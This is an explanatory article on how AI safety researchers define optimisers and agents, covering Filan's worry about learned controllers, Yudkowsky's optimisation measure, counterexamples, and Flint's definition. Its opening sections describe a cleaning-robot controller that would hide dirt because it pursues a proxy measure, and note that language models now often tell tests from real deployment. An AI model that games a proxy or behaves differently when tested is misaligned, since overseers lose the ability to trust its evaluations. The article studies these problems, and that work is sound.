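# What makes a system an optimiser or an agent, and why the difference matters for AI safety

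## The problem of recognising an optimiser

In AI safety research, an optimiser is a system that itself steers towards high scores on some objective function, which is a rule that gives every possible outcome or option a score. An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. A bottle cap is neither, because it has its useful effect only because somebody else wanted that effect and made the cap accordingly. Most people agree on easy cases, such as counting a chess player but not a bottle cap, but researchers have proposed several incompatible rules for drawing the line, and these classify thermostats, bodily organs and trained neural networks differently. The question matters for AI safety because training produces neural networks automatically, and their developers often do not know whether the result is an optimiser, an agent or neither.

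Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, described the practical worry in 2018. A programmer uses reinforcement learning to find a controller, a neural network that takes in an observation and returns an action, that earns high reward. Unknown to the programmer, the controller does some optimising of its own, choosing actions by how well they score on a measure that has so far correlated closely with the reward but differs from it. Filan would be wary of deploying such a controller because its optimising might lead to a strange outcome that nobody wanted.

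For example, suppose the trainers of a cleaning robot reward it for every patch of floor that is actually clean, while its controller scores options by how little dirt the camera will register. The two measures agree in a bare training room, but in a house with a dust sheet lying about, the controller would score covering the dirt with the sheet as highly as cleaning it up.

### How training produces a controller

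A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit combines its input numbers, using adjustable strengths called weights, and passes the result on. The programmer chooses how the units are arranged but not the weights, which determine nearly everything about what a given network does.

Training sets them, usually by some form of gradient descent. The method starts from some initial weights *w*₀ and repeats one small correction:

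*w*ₖ₊₁ = *w*ₖ − *h*ₖ ∇*f*(*w*ₖ)

Here *f* is the objective function, which in this case measures error, so lower values are better. Reversing its sign turns it back into a score where higher is better. The gradient ∇*f* gives the direction in which *f* rises fastest, and the minus sign moves the weights the opposite way. The number *h*ₖ sets the step size. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains that a small enough step lowers *f* whenever the gradient is not zero, though very small steps make progress slow.

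Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for tasks that call for a series of actions. At each step *t* the system updates an internal state *z*ₜ from what it observes and chooses an action *a*ₜ = π(*z*ₜ). The function π is the policy, the rule by which a system turns what it observes into what it does, and Filan's "controller" is a policy in the form of a neural network. A reward function *R* scores each action in the situation *s*ₜ where the system took it. The aim, in the formulation of the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is a policy with the highest expected total reward:

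*V*(π) = E[ *R*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + *R*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + … + *R*(*s*_T, *a*_T) ]

The letter E stands for the average over everything that chance might do along the way.

Filan's scenario is possible because, in the standard set-up, the controller never receives the reward as an input. The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the controller's weights between actions, and the controller chooses using only its observations and those weights. If it rates its options by some measure, that measure is whatever training happened to leave in the weights. Two controllers with different measures will collect the same reward as long as they act alike in training, so training on that reward does not favour either one.

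### Optimised for something, or optimising for it

Gradient descent is one of the clearest examples of an optimiser, since it improves a score step by step. What an optimiser produces does not have to be an optimiser itself. The designers of a can opener, for example, compared shapes and rejected the ones that slipped or jammed. The result suits its purpose so well that a stranger could probably guess the purpose by looking at it. The can opener is therefore an optimised object, meaning a thing shaped by an optimiser to serve a purpose. But it does not rank alternatives or look for another way to open an unusually thick lid. Its designers made some of the choices earlier, and the person turning the handle makes the rest.

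Optimisers can also produce other optimisers. Loosely speaking, evolution searched for bodies that reproduce well, and it produced not only livers but also people, who make plans. Those plans only partly match what evolution selected for. If people cared about reproduction for its own sake, far more of them would donate eggs and sperm.

A trained network could resemble the can opener or the person. Developers often say that a system "maximises its reward", which is a fair description of the training's purpose but a guess about the finished system. The system might be optimising for the reward, for something that correlated with the reward in training, or for nothing at all.

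### What Filan wanted from a definition

Filan wanted programmers to be able to look at an algorithm and tell whether it does optimisation. They need a definition to do that, and he set conditions for a good one.

Filan argued that whether a system is an optimiser should be objective, not dependent on who is observing it. He was objecting to the idea that an optimiser is a system whose behaviour we cannot usefully predict mechanically, but can predict by assuming that it does nearly as well as possible on some objective. Under this definition, a chess program is an optimiser for its opponent but not for its programmer, who could work out every move from the code given enough computing time. In Filan's scenario, the person who needs to know whether a system is an optimiser has its code, like the programmer. He gave the example of UCB, a short algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options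 with unknown payoffs, which favours options that have done well or that it has seldom tried. He argued that even if he understood a machine running UCB down to the physics, it would still seem to him to be running an optimisation algorithm.

Researchers disagree about whether any definition can be objective. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that testing for any of these properties requires making a choice first. The goal is the most troublesome. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. Formally, a reward function that gives zero to everything is consistent with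 any behaviour, since every action scores the same. An observer therefore needs a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful. Abel and colleagues call the full set of these choices a reference frame and conclude that agency is always relative to one. They offer this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work.

This may not defeat Filan's condition. Velocity is also relative to a frame, and two physicists who agree on the frame get the same number. If a definition stated its frame, the programmer and a stranger would reach the same verdict on the same controller, whereas under the prediction-based definition they can disagree. It still matters who picks the frame, though. If the choice is arbitrary, a developer keen to release a product could pick a frame in which the controller does not count as an optimiser.

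Filan also wanted a definition that a programmer could check from the source code. Watching the system's behaviour would be misleading in his scenario, because the controller's measure and the reward have agreed so far, and more tests of the same kind would add little. His model for a better check was gradient ascent, which is gradient descent with the sign reversed. One can tell from how the algorithm works that each pass improves the objective a bit. Such a check is much harder for a neural network than the phrase "source code" suggests, because the code that runs a network consists largely of instructions to multiply and add. If there is an optimisation algorithm in a controller, it is in the weights, which nobody wrote and which have no comments to explain them.

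Finally, the check should work before anyone runs the system, since much of the point of the definition is to help people avoid running optimisers they did not mean to build. Trying out a controller that acts on the real world already means using it. Simulated tests avoid that danger, but good behaviour in them is weaker evidence than it was in 2018, because language models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

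These conditions are strict, perhaps too strict. In a later review of his own argument, Filan still held that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works, but wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had produced the definition he had asked for.

### Optimisers, agents and the industry's "agent"

"Optimiser" and "agent" overlap in meaning but are not synonyms. Few people would call gradient descent an agent, because it changes numbers in a computer's memory and has no surroundings to act on in the ordinary sense. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a reference page from a research group that works on the theory of agents, treats an agent as a special type of optimisation process. It uses "optimisation" broadly, to mean anything that steers the future into a smaller region of possible states, so a ball rolling into a valley counts, even though the ball is not an agent. Dovetail adds that the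 terminology is not settled. In reinforcement learning, "agent" means whatever chooses the actions, so even a policy that chose them at random would be called an agent.

Since about 2025 the software industry has mostly used "agent" to mean a language model with tools. The model writes a request, such as to search the web or edit a file, and a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result. This cycle repeats until the task is finished or the program stops it. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) defined an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He had earlier collected 211 definitions from other people, which a language model sorted into 13 groups. The agreement he hoped for was still incomplete, and within three weeks Willison (2025) was complaining that OpenAI's press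 material defined an agent as any system that can work independently on a user's behalf, with no mention of tools or loops.

Bent (2025) argues in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* that researchers use "agent" for very different systems. For example, of two papers about "agents" from the same AI conference, one links language models together to make medical decisions, and the other uses reinforcement learning to train systems for tasks such as hide and seek. Bent also quotes researchers who warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term". She proposes that, at a minimum, an agent must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through planning in several steps, and keep a representation of the environment that persists between interactions. A robot vacuum cleaner meets this standard, but basic chatbots and image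 classifiers do not. A language model with tools, which the industry now calls an agent, is a borderline case that depends on how it is built.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 commercial products, calls existing definitions of an agent "nebulous" and does not choose among them. Its own selection criteria included reliably making at least three tool calls without help, having write access to a computer, and handling a range of tasks. The robot vacuum cleaner, an agent by Bent's standard, would fail at least the last of these. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* distinguishes "AI agents" from "agentic AI", which it reserves for several agents working in coordination, but many writers use the two terms interchangeably.

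In *Defining AI Agents*, a compendium of criteria and measurements, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found that AI agents still had no standard definition. OpenAI continued to stress independent work on the user's behalf, while Anthropic's definition focused on language models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Lassiter and Bent list ways to measure what they call agenticness, without choosing a definition. They divide it into five dimensions: interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time.

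Many of these measurements assess how well a system performs, which is a different question from Filan's. One scores navigation by averaging over trials. Each successful trial earns the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route the system took, and each failed trial earns zero. A robot hand-programmed with the shortest route would get full marks. The compendium also covers internal design, distinguishing systems that reason over a model of their environment from those that follow fixed condition-and-response rules, but it counts both as agents.

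The industry's definition does have an advantage that Filan would recognise. Anyone can check whether a system meets it by reading the source code before running anything, because the loop and the tools are in the surrounding program. But the "goal" in the definition is the task that a user or another program has assigned. Reading the code doesn't reveal whether the weights of the model inside the loop contain a measure that differs from that task, which is the question Filan began with. Filan's controller would not meet the definition, because it has no tools and no language model.

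The main proposals for a better test use different criteria. The outcome criterion, which Filan restates in his later note *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, counts a system as optimising for a goal if the goal is better achieved than it would be with the system absent or randomly scrambled. A bottle cap and a liver both seem to pass this test. Alex Flint counts a system as optimising if it moves towards the same small set of states from many starting points, even when something knocks it off course. The philosopher Daniel Dennett asks whether we predict a thing's behaviour best by treating it as a rational holder of beliefs and desires. Zachary Kenton and colleagues ask whether a system would act differently if its actions had different consequences. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its own definition on this causal one. Evan Hubinger, whom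 Filan interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), looks for an optimisation algorithm inside the trained model, and calls a model that runs one a mesa-optimiser.

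## Optimisation as reaching an improbable outcome

Optimisers bring about outcomes that would hardly ever happen by chance. Randomly shuffling the parts of a car's air conditioner would almost never produce something that cools the car, and a chess player who picked legal moves at random would rarely win. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a numerical measure of this improbability. He sketched it in the essay *Optimization* and worked it out in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Much of the later argument about the outcome criterion starts from this measure.

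### Yudkowsky's measure

The measure needs two things: a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a way to say how large a set of outcomes is. If the list of outcomes is finite, counting will do. Take the outcome that the process reached, count the outcomes at least as good (including that one), divide by the number of all outcomes, and take minus the base-2 logarithm:

optimisation power = −log₂( outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all outcomes )

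Yudkowsky measures optimisation in bits. Reaching the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because 2 of the 8 are at least that good, and reaching the best scores 3. Each extra bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached, so 20 bits corresponds to about one in a million. He used a logarithm because the raw fractions soon become unmanageably small. For example, someone who kept reordering the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

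The number of bits depends only on how outcomes are ranked, not on how much better one is than another. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it to the safe setting counts as one bit of optimisation, the same as forcing a coin to land heads.

The measure also ignores effort. A process that tries every possibility in turn scores as well as one that goes straight to the answer. Yudkowsky proposed accounting for effort separately, by dividing optimisation power by the resources used and calling the result intelligence. By that definition, evolution has a lot of optimisation power but little intelligence, because it uses so many resources.

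He also meant the score to serve as evidence. It reflects how surprising an outcome would be without an optimiser, so a high score should make an observer suspect one. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that the inference also depends on how well an optimiser would do. If we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

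A further difficulty is that the formula doesn't identify which system did the optimising, as Yudkowsky's example of a Toyota Corolla shows. The car contains something like 10²⁹ atoms, and only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange them would make a vehicle. Better cars are possible, so the Corolla is not optimal, but its designers had to hit a tiny target to produce it. The bits should be credited to the designers, and the car is the object they optimised. The formula can't make this distinction because its only inputs are an outcome and a ranking.

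### The bottle cap and the liver

One way to assign the credit is to compare the result with what would have happened if the system were absent or scrambled, as the outcome criterion does. Filan classed Yudkowsky's measure with this counterfactual definition. The two are compatible if we replace the measure's count of outcomes with the probability of each outcome in the system's absence. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes that replacement, so a score of 2 bits means that, without the system, the chance of an outcome at least this good was one in four.

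Filan's first counterexample was a bottle cap. He credited it to Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, who thought of it while they were talking. A secure cap makes water much more likely to stay in the bottle instead of evaporating or spilling.

A small calculation shows how well the cap does. Suppose there are 100 water molecules, and with the bottle open each is equally likely to be inside or outside. That gives 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, all equally likely. Rank them by the number of molecules inside. The cap produces the top arrangement, and no other is as good:

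−log₂( 1 ÷ 2¹⁰⁰ ) = 100 bits

This is 80 bits more than a process scores for hitting a one-in-a-million target. A poor cap that let ten molecules escape would still score about 56 bits, since only about 1.9 × 10¹³ arrangements have 90 or more molecules inside. The score also grows with the amount of water, so the same cap on a bottle with 200 molecules would score 200 bits, even though it works the same way.

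To Filan the cap was just a rigid object, and an optimised object like the Corolla.

Filan's second counterexample was his own liver. If it vanished or behaved very differently, he would die and stop earning, and his bank balance would be far lower. Given how the rest of his body works, he also found it hard to imagine anything his liver could do that would make him much richer. Under the counterfactual definition, his liver is therefore an excellent optimiser of his bank balance.

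Filan thought it more accurate to say that the liver breaks down toxins, makes proteins and produces chemicals for digestion. He could explain its connection with money without supposing that it pursues money. Evolution, roughly an optimiser for reproduction, produced the liver, and much of what helps an animal reproduce also affects a person's ability to earn. People also need to digest food to earn anything. Flint's rule, from *The ground of optimization* (2020), avoids both awkward conclusions. The cap fails the rule because escaped water does not return, and Flint applies the rule to the earner and the economy as a whole instead of the liver.

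### Whether a simpler description will do

Yudkowsky dealt with the cap by adding a condition. He thought we should describe a system as an optimiser only if this improves our predictions and no better description avoids the idea of optimisation. If a coin always lands heads, we don't need to suppose that it wants to, because "the coin always comes up heads" already covers the facts. An opponent of the chess computer Deep Blue, however, can predict its victory much more easily than its moves. With billiard balls, we usually have to follow every collision to predict where they will stop.

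Like the coin, the cap is not an optimiser by Yudkowsky's full definition, because we can predict what it will do from the description "a rigid object of this shape". Filan accepted this but was uncomfortable with the reason. He thought that a system should surely still count as an optimiser if it fell short of its objective in complicated ways that anyone could easily predict from its source code.

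The condition also makes the answer depend on who is predicting, which Filan objected to and Yudkowsky acknowledged. A sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain as a machine, without needing to mention what the person wants. In the discussion under *Measuring Optimization Power*, one participant applied the argument to draughts, saying that playing it would seem to require no optimisation because a program can play it provably correctly. Others replied that something may still have had to optimise to find the solution to the game.

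Filan chose the liver because it is complex and hard to describe, so that no short mechanical description would rule it out. It is less clear whether Yudkowsky's condition rules it out. Filan regarded the ordinary biological description as less precise than the one in terms of money, but one reader could not see why. Another reader suggested looking at the steps between cause and effect. The liver affects income only through health, so "promotes health" describes it better than "promotes income". Without some limit, this reasoning would make every object a maximiser of exactly the effects it has. The reader therefore proposed penalising complicated descriptions, with complexity measured relative to the describer's concepts. A doctor and a layperson could then disagree about what the liver optimises, and Filan had wanted to avoid that kind of disagreement.

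### Downstream from an optimiser

In a different reply, one reader kept the counterfactual test but changed its conclusion. Optimisers produced both the cap and the liver, so the reader proposed that a high score shows only that a system is "downstream from an optimizer" of the objective. This conclusion is sensible for the cap, since people who wanted to keep water in bottles made it.

Filan answered that the Earth's crust would then be downstream from an optimiser of the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be no hotels without the crust, even though nobody made the crust in order to have hotels. His liver would likewise be downstream from an optimiser of his income. The reader then also required the optimiser to be among the causes of the system. This rules out the crust, which is far older than any hotel company, and seems to rule out the liver, because evolution was not selecting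 for his income.

Even with this repair, the proposal cannot serve as a definition of an optimiser, because it uses the word "optimiser" itself. It also doesn't help us decide whether Filan's controller is an optimiser. Training is an optimiser, so every successfully trained controller is downstream from one, whether or not the controller does any optimising itself.

### Optimisers that make no difference

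The bottle cap and the liver pass the counterfactual test but are not optimisers. Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* uses a thought experiment from moral philosophy to describe the opposite failure, in which an optimiser does not pass the test.

Many people find it plausible that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she could have done otherwise. Frankfurt cases, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, attempt to refute this. In one such case, Alice decides to kill Bob and shoots him. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided against it. The chip never activates. Alice could not have avoided shooting Bob, yet she seems fully responsible because she did it for her own reasons.

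In Filan's version, he is playing Go, imagining the results of various moves and choosing those that make a win more likely. Shin Jinseo, one of the world's best players, is standing behind him without his knowledge and would take over if Filan vanished or started playing terribly. Suppose Filan wins 60% of the time and Shin would win 99%. Removing Filan would then improve his side's chances, so by the counterfactual definition he is not optimising to win and, if anything, is optimising to lose.

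Yudkowsky's original count is unaffected by this case, because Shin's presence does not change how many final positions are wins. The version with a default distribution is affected, since a win measures only about 0.01 bits if the default chance of winning is 99%. The same problem can arise without a hidden Go master. When either of two pilots could land a plane, removing the one at the controls makes little difference to whether it lands, even though she is steering it.

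One commenter replied that Filan may have chosen the wrong goal. Failing to let Shin play was a shortcoming if the player only wanted his side to win, but he was doing well if he wanted to win by himself or have fun. The commenter recognised the risk that, with enough freedom in choosing goals, any behaviour counts as perfect optimisation for exactly that behaviour. Requiring the goals to be simple would reduce this problem.

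The reply still doesn't handle mistakes well. The player does not know that Shin is there. The commenter imagined a woman who has spent her life in a room with a button and has overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, when in fact it destroys them. She loves paintings, so she presses it often, and an observer who looked only at results would conclude that she wants to destroy them. To get her goal right, the observer has to take her beliefs into account as well as the outcome. He could assume the same starting beliefs for every agent, but then agents with different ones will look foolish. Or he could try to extract her beliefs from her, which nobody knows how to do in general.

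### The choices behind a score

Every score depends on the ranking of outcomes, on how one measures the set of outcomes, and on the baseline that represents the absence of optimisation. Changing any of these changes the score of the same cap on the same bottle:

| Ranking | What counts as one outcome | Baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More molecules inside is better | An arrangement of the 100 molecules | Each molecule has a 50% chance of being inside | 100 bits |
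| At least half inside is good, anything less is bad | An arrangement of the 100 molecules | Each molecule has a 50% chance of being inside | 0.9 bits |
| More molecules inside is better | The number of molecules inside, from 0 to 100 | All 101 numbers are equally likely | 6.7 bits |
| More molecules inside is better | An arrangement of the 100 molecules | Each molecule has a 90% chance of being inside | 15 bits |

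The ranking can be chosen after the fact to make any outcome look optimised. If 30 coin flips produce a random-looking sequence, one can always suppose that a mind wanted that sequence, which would count as 30 bits of optimisation. The economist Robin Hanson raised this worry in a comment on Yudkowsky's first essay, though he added that it seemed to cause little trouble in practice. Yudkowsky replied that a claim about preferences has to predict something in advance. Most things that we usefully call optimisers keep the same preferences for longer than we watch them, so we can infer their preferences from some of their behaviour and test that inference on the rest.

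The baseline, meaning how likely an outcome is by default, is harder to settle. Getting a taco should score more in a desert than in Berkeley, where tacos are easy to get. But a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that working out how likely a taco is by default is nearly the whole problem. The same commenter imagined two adjacent buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more, even though both are equally easy to press.

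A related objection from Demski appears in the discussion of *Optimisation Measures* (2023). In an example of Yudkowsky's, a friend is driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city, and he can predict that they will arrive but not which turns the friend will take. The natural baseline is a friend who turns at random at each junction. Yudkowsky does not believe that his friend drives like that, so to construct the baseline he must set aside the friend's purpose while keeping everything else he knows about the city. This requires him to know already where the agent is. Demski suspected that any algorithm for this would contain an "agency detector", and he regarded the measure as a way to check agents that one has already found.

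Defenders of the measure can say that it was only meant to measure how much optimisation there is. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one defender compared it to length, since objects have length but nobody defines an object as a thing that has length. This is a fair defence of the formula, but it doesn't provide the definition Filan asked for.

### Later measures

A ranking of three outcomes doesn't show whether the second best is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. Several researchers have therefore tried to measure optimisation using utilities, which are numerical scores for how good each outcome is. Utilities have no natural zero or unit. Adding a constant to all of them, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the preferences they represent, so it shouldn't change the optimisation score either.

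*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring each utility relative to that of the worst outcome, then asking what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. Reaching the best one gives a share of 4/7, which is a score of 0.8 bits. Adding a fourth outcome with a utility of minus a million and no chance of happening lowers the share to about 1/3 and raises the score to 1.6 bits. The measure is not much use because an impossible outcome can change the score this much.

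Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, approached the problem from the other end, by listing what a good measure should do. It should:

- change smoothly when the probabilities or utilities change;
- stay the same when someone multiplies all utilities by a positive number;
- stay the same when someone adds a constant to them;
- give zero when an action leaves expected utility unchanged;
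- give a higher score to an action with higher expected utility;
- score a random mixture of two actions at the average of their scores.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also wanted the measure to be "interesting and not weird", meaning roughly that it should provide information that expected utility does not. They proved that any measure meeting the six formal conditions is an expected utility, with the zero moved to the baseline and the unit fixed in some way. One example is the gain in expected utility divided by the difference in utility between two chosen outcomes. A cleverly chosen unit might still make such a measure interesting, so they took the result as moderately strong evidence, rather than proof, that no measure can have everything on their list.

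Yudkowsky's measure fails the first, fourth and fifth conditions. With eight equally likely outcomes, someone who does nothing scores about 1.1 bits on average. The measure fails the fifth condition when the utilities are again 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.6 bits. A coin toss between the worst and best outcomes has a lower expected utility, 2, but a higher score, 0.8 bits.

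The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the sixth condition. His measure starts from disturbance, meaning how far an action shifts the probabilities of outcomes from their defaults, whether for better or worse. The optimisation in an action is then the smallest disturbance that could have achieved a result at least as good:

optimisation = min *D*( *p* ‖ *p*′ ), over every *p*′ with expected utility at least as high as the action's

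Here *p* is the default distribution and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. An action that greatly disturbs the world for a small gain gets a low score, because most of the disturbance was wasted. An action that makes things worse gets a negative score, whose size is the least disturbance needed to get back to something as good as the start. This combined measure meets the first five conditions.

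None of this excludes the bottle cap. Any measure that meets the fourth and fifth conditions must give a positive score to whatever raises expected utility above the baseline, and the cap does that if the utility function favours keeping the water in. The measure's only inputs are two sets of probabilities and a utility function, so a controller that plans and one that follows a fixed table of responses will get the same score if they produce the same outcomes.

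A commenter questioned the two conditions. Robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it may pay less than a menial job, but it is harder, so the commenter asked why it should involve less optimisation. The reply was that we may want to give credit only for useful optimisation. The outcome criterion has tended to conflate how difficult an outcome is to reach with how desirable it is.

### Optimisation as shortening a description

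John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) connects optimisation with data compression. An efficient code gives short descriptions to common things and long ones to rare things, as Morse code uses one symbol for "e" and four for "q". If a model gives a state *x* the probability *P*(*x*), the best code for that model describes *x* in −log₂ *P*(*x*) bits. Wentworth chooses a model in which the desired states are probable, whether or not they are probable in reality. Optimising the world then means changing it so that that model's code can describe it in fewer bits.

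Suppose a builder gives a pile of timber a utility of 0, a half-built house 1 and a finished house 2. Let each state's probability in the model be proportional to 2 raised to its utility, which gives 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Describing the states then takes about 2.8, 1.8 and 0.8 bits, so turning the timber into a finished house shortens the description by 2 bits. The same construction works for any utility function on a finite set of states, so maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising the expected description length. Wentworth also split that expected length into two parts, one for how unpredictable the world is and one for how far its probabilities are from the model's. If the first part cannot change, optimising means bringing the world's probabilities closer to the model's.

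The number of bits in this scheme depends on the scale chosen for the utilities. If the builder doubles all the utilities, the preferences stay the same, but the house saves 4 bits instead of 2. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that the extra bits are just extra utility relabelled as bits.

The commenter localdeity objected that the saving need not match the effort. If ten heavy rocks sit in a wall with ten rows of ten holes, putting them all in the top row narrows down the possibilities as much as putting them all in the bottom row, but takes much more lifting. Wentworth replied that the lifting uses energy that could have served other ends, so the calculation should cover more of the world than the wall.

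Wentworth also pointed out that the scheme need not include an optimiser at all, because it describes a world becoming more like a certain model without specifying what causes the change. He hoped to prove that a system which steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a search process and a world model, an internal representation it can use to predict the results of its actions. Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a precise theorem and a proof or disproof. If such a theorem held, a sufficiently impressive outcome would be good evidence that the system producing it contains both.

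Dovetail's *Defining optimization* still lists the capped bottle among its difficult cases. In a 2023 draft, *The optimization toolbox*, Alex Altair proposed comparing a system's path with its average behaviour from many starting conditions. A commenter on the draft thought comparisons with a default were the wrong way to explain why the cap is not an optimiser. The commenter's explanation was that the cap stops keeping the water in when its surroundings change.

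## Optimisation as reaching a target despite disturbance

A homing torpedo turns back towards its target if a current pushes it off course, whereas a bottle cap does nothing about water that has already escaped. Researchers have long treated the torpedo's kind of recovery as the mark of a system with a purpose, and Flint's 2020 definition is a modern version of the idea.

### Purpose as error correction

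Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, described purpose in terms of an object's behaviour, ignoring its material and internal workings. They rejected the view that every machine is purposeful. A clock's makers have a purpose, but the clock itself does not move towards any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but its owner can also fire it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful in its own right because it uses negative feedback, meaning that its remaining error relative to the target controls what it does next.

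According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device did not succeed, but the paper became central to cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals.

Feedback does not guarantee that a system will reach its target. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that steers towards a moving light and corrects itself too strongly. It overshoots, receives an even stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further on the other side, and misses. They compared it with patients with cerebellar disease, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby later built a machine, the homeostat, that could change how it corrected itself. If one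 of its four linked units strayed outside set limits, a switch rewired that unit at random, and the rewiring continued until the whole machine was stable.

Rosenblueth and colleagues counted behaviour as purposeful only if the object itself supplied the energy, which presumably excludes a ball rolling downhill. They admitted their definition was vague, since it depends on whether an observer can interpret the behaviour as aimed at something.

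### The parts of an optimising system

Flint kept the error correction but dropped the energy requirement. He also stopped treating the object separately from its surroundings. An optimising system, in *The ground of optimization*, is a whole physical system, including both whatever does the steering and whatever it steers. The definition has four parts:

- The configuration space is the set of all states the system could be in.
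- The target set is a small set of those states.
- The basin of attraction is a larger set of states, and from any of them the system tends to move into the target set.
- If something disturbs the system on the way, it still heads for the same target set.

Flint imagined sealing a team of builders in a chamber with food, power, materials and a blueprint. The chamber tends towards a state that contains the house in the blueprint. If someone sneaks in at night and removes a wall, the builders put up another one the next day. But the basin doesn't include every possible state of the chamber. If someone scrambled the chamber's atoms thoroughly enough, no builders would be left to build the house.

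### Finding the square root of two

Flint's simplest example is a short program that finds √2, about 1.414, by gradient descent. It minimises *f*(*x*) = (*x*² − 2)², which is zero at √2 and at −√2 and positive everywhere else. The gradient is 4*x*(*x*² − 2), so with a step size of 0.05 each pass replaces the estimate *x* as follows:

*x*_new = *x* − 0.05 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2)

At a starting estimate of 1, the gradient is −4 and the next estimate is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. The three after that are 1.334, 1.393 and 1.410.

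Now suppose that someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if a stranger changed a variable they were using. This one carries on from the new value, and what happens then depends on the value:

| New estimate | Next three estimates | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.354, 1.399, 1.411 | √2 |
| −1 | −1.2, −1.334, −1.393 | −√2 |
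| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Stuck at 0, where the gradient is zero |
| 3 | −1.2, −1.334, −1.393 | −√2 |
| 4 | −7.2, 64.6, about −54,000 | Never settles |

The program recovers from 1.8 but not from −1, because the basin of √2 has an edge at 0. Every estimate between 0 and about 2.65 leads back to √2. If either root counts as an answer, the target set has two members and the program also recovers from −1 and 3. Starting from 4, it behaves like the machine that oversteers towards the light.

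Flint described the starting set as every number that the computer can represent, which is too broad. His own code uses a much smaller step size, 0.001, but its estimates still grow without limit if they start beyond about 22.4 in either direction. The program also recovers only from changes to this variable. Changing the memory that holds its instructions would probably break it.

### Flint's verdicts

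Flint applied the definition to a series of cases, including the bottle cap and liver that Filan had used against the outcome criterion.

| System | Possible target | What a disturbance does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Ball at the bottom | After a push, the ball rolls back down | Optimising system |
| Tree in fertile ground | A tree of full size | After losing a branch, the tree keeps growing | Optimising system |
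| Person earning money, with the whole economy | A high bank balance | The person finds a way round many obstacles | Optimising system |
| Moving billiard balls | A particular final arrangement | Moving one ball leads to a different arrangement | Not one |
| Satellite | Its present orbit | A nudge puts it in a new orbit for good | Not one |
| Capped bottle | All the water inside | A molecule placed outside stays outside | Not one |
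| The universe | Maximum disorder | Disorder keeps increasing, but the target is nearly the whole space | Not one, or an extremely weak one |

The capped bottle also fails to count as an optimiser for a second reason, which Flint regarded as another form of the first. The water ends up inside only if it starts there, so the basin is no larger than the target set. Much the same is true of a rock on a beach, which ends up in one piece only if it starts that way.

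Some of the other verdicts are less secure, because they depend on the target Flint chose. The billiard table is an optimising system if the target is "all the balls at rest, wherever they are", because friction eventually stops every ball, wherever it started and whoever moved it. Flint wrote that the table is not robust in any respect. His essay is also inconsistent about the satellite, which it later gives as an example of a system that settles into a stable loop of target states.

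One reader observed that changing what counts as part of the system can also change which target a satellite is optimising for. A satellite with thrusters to hold it in its orbit is an optimising system for that orbit, and air resistance is the disturbance. Without thrusters, a low satellite is an optimising system for becoming wreckage on the ground, and anything that pushed it back up would be the disturbance. Another reader thought that Flint's test depends mostly on which target sets seem natural to an observer, and that this depends on what the observer has seen before. This is awkward for anyone who, like Filan, wants an objective definition.

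### Three ways in which optimising systems differ

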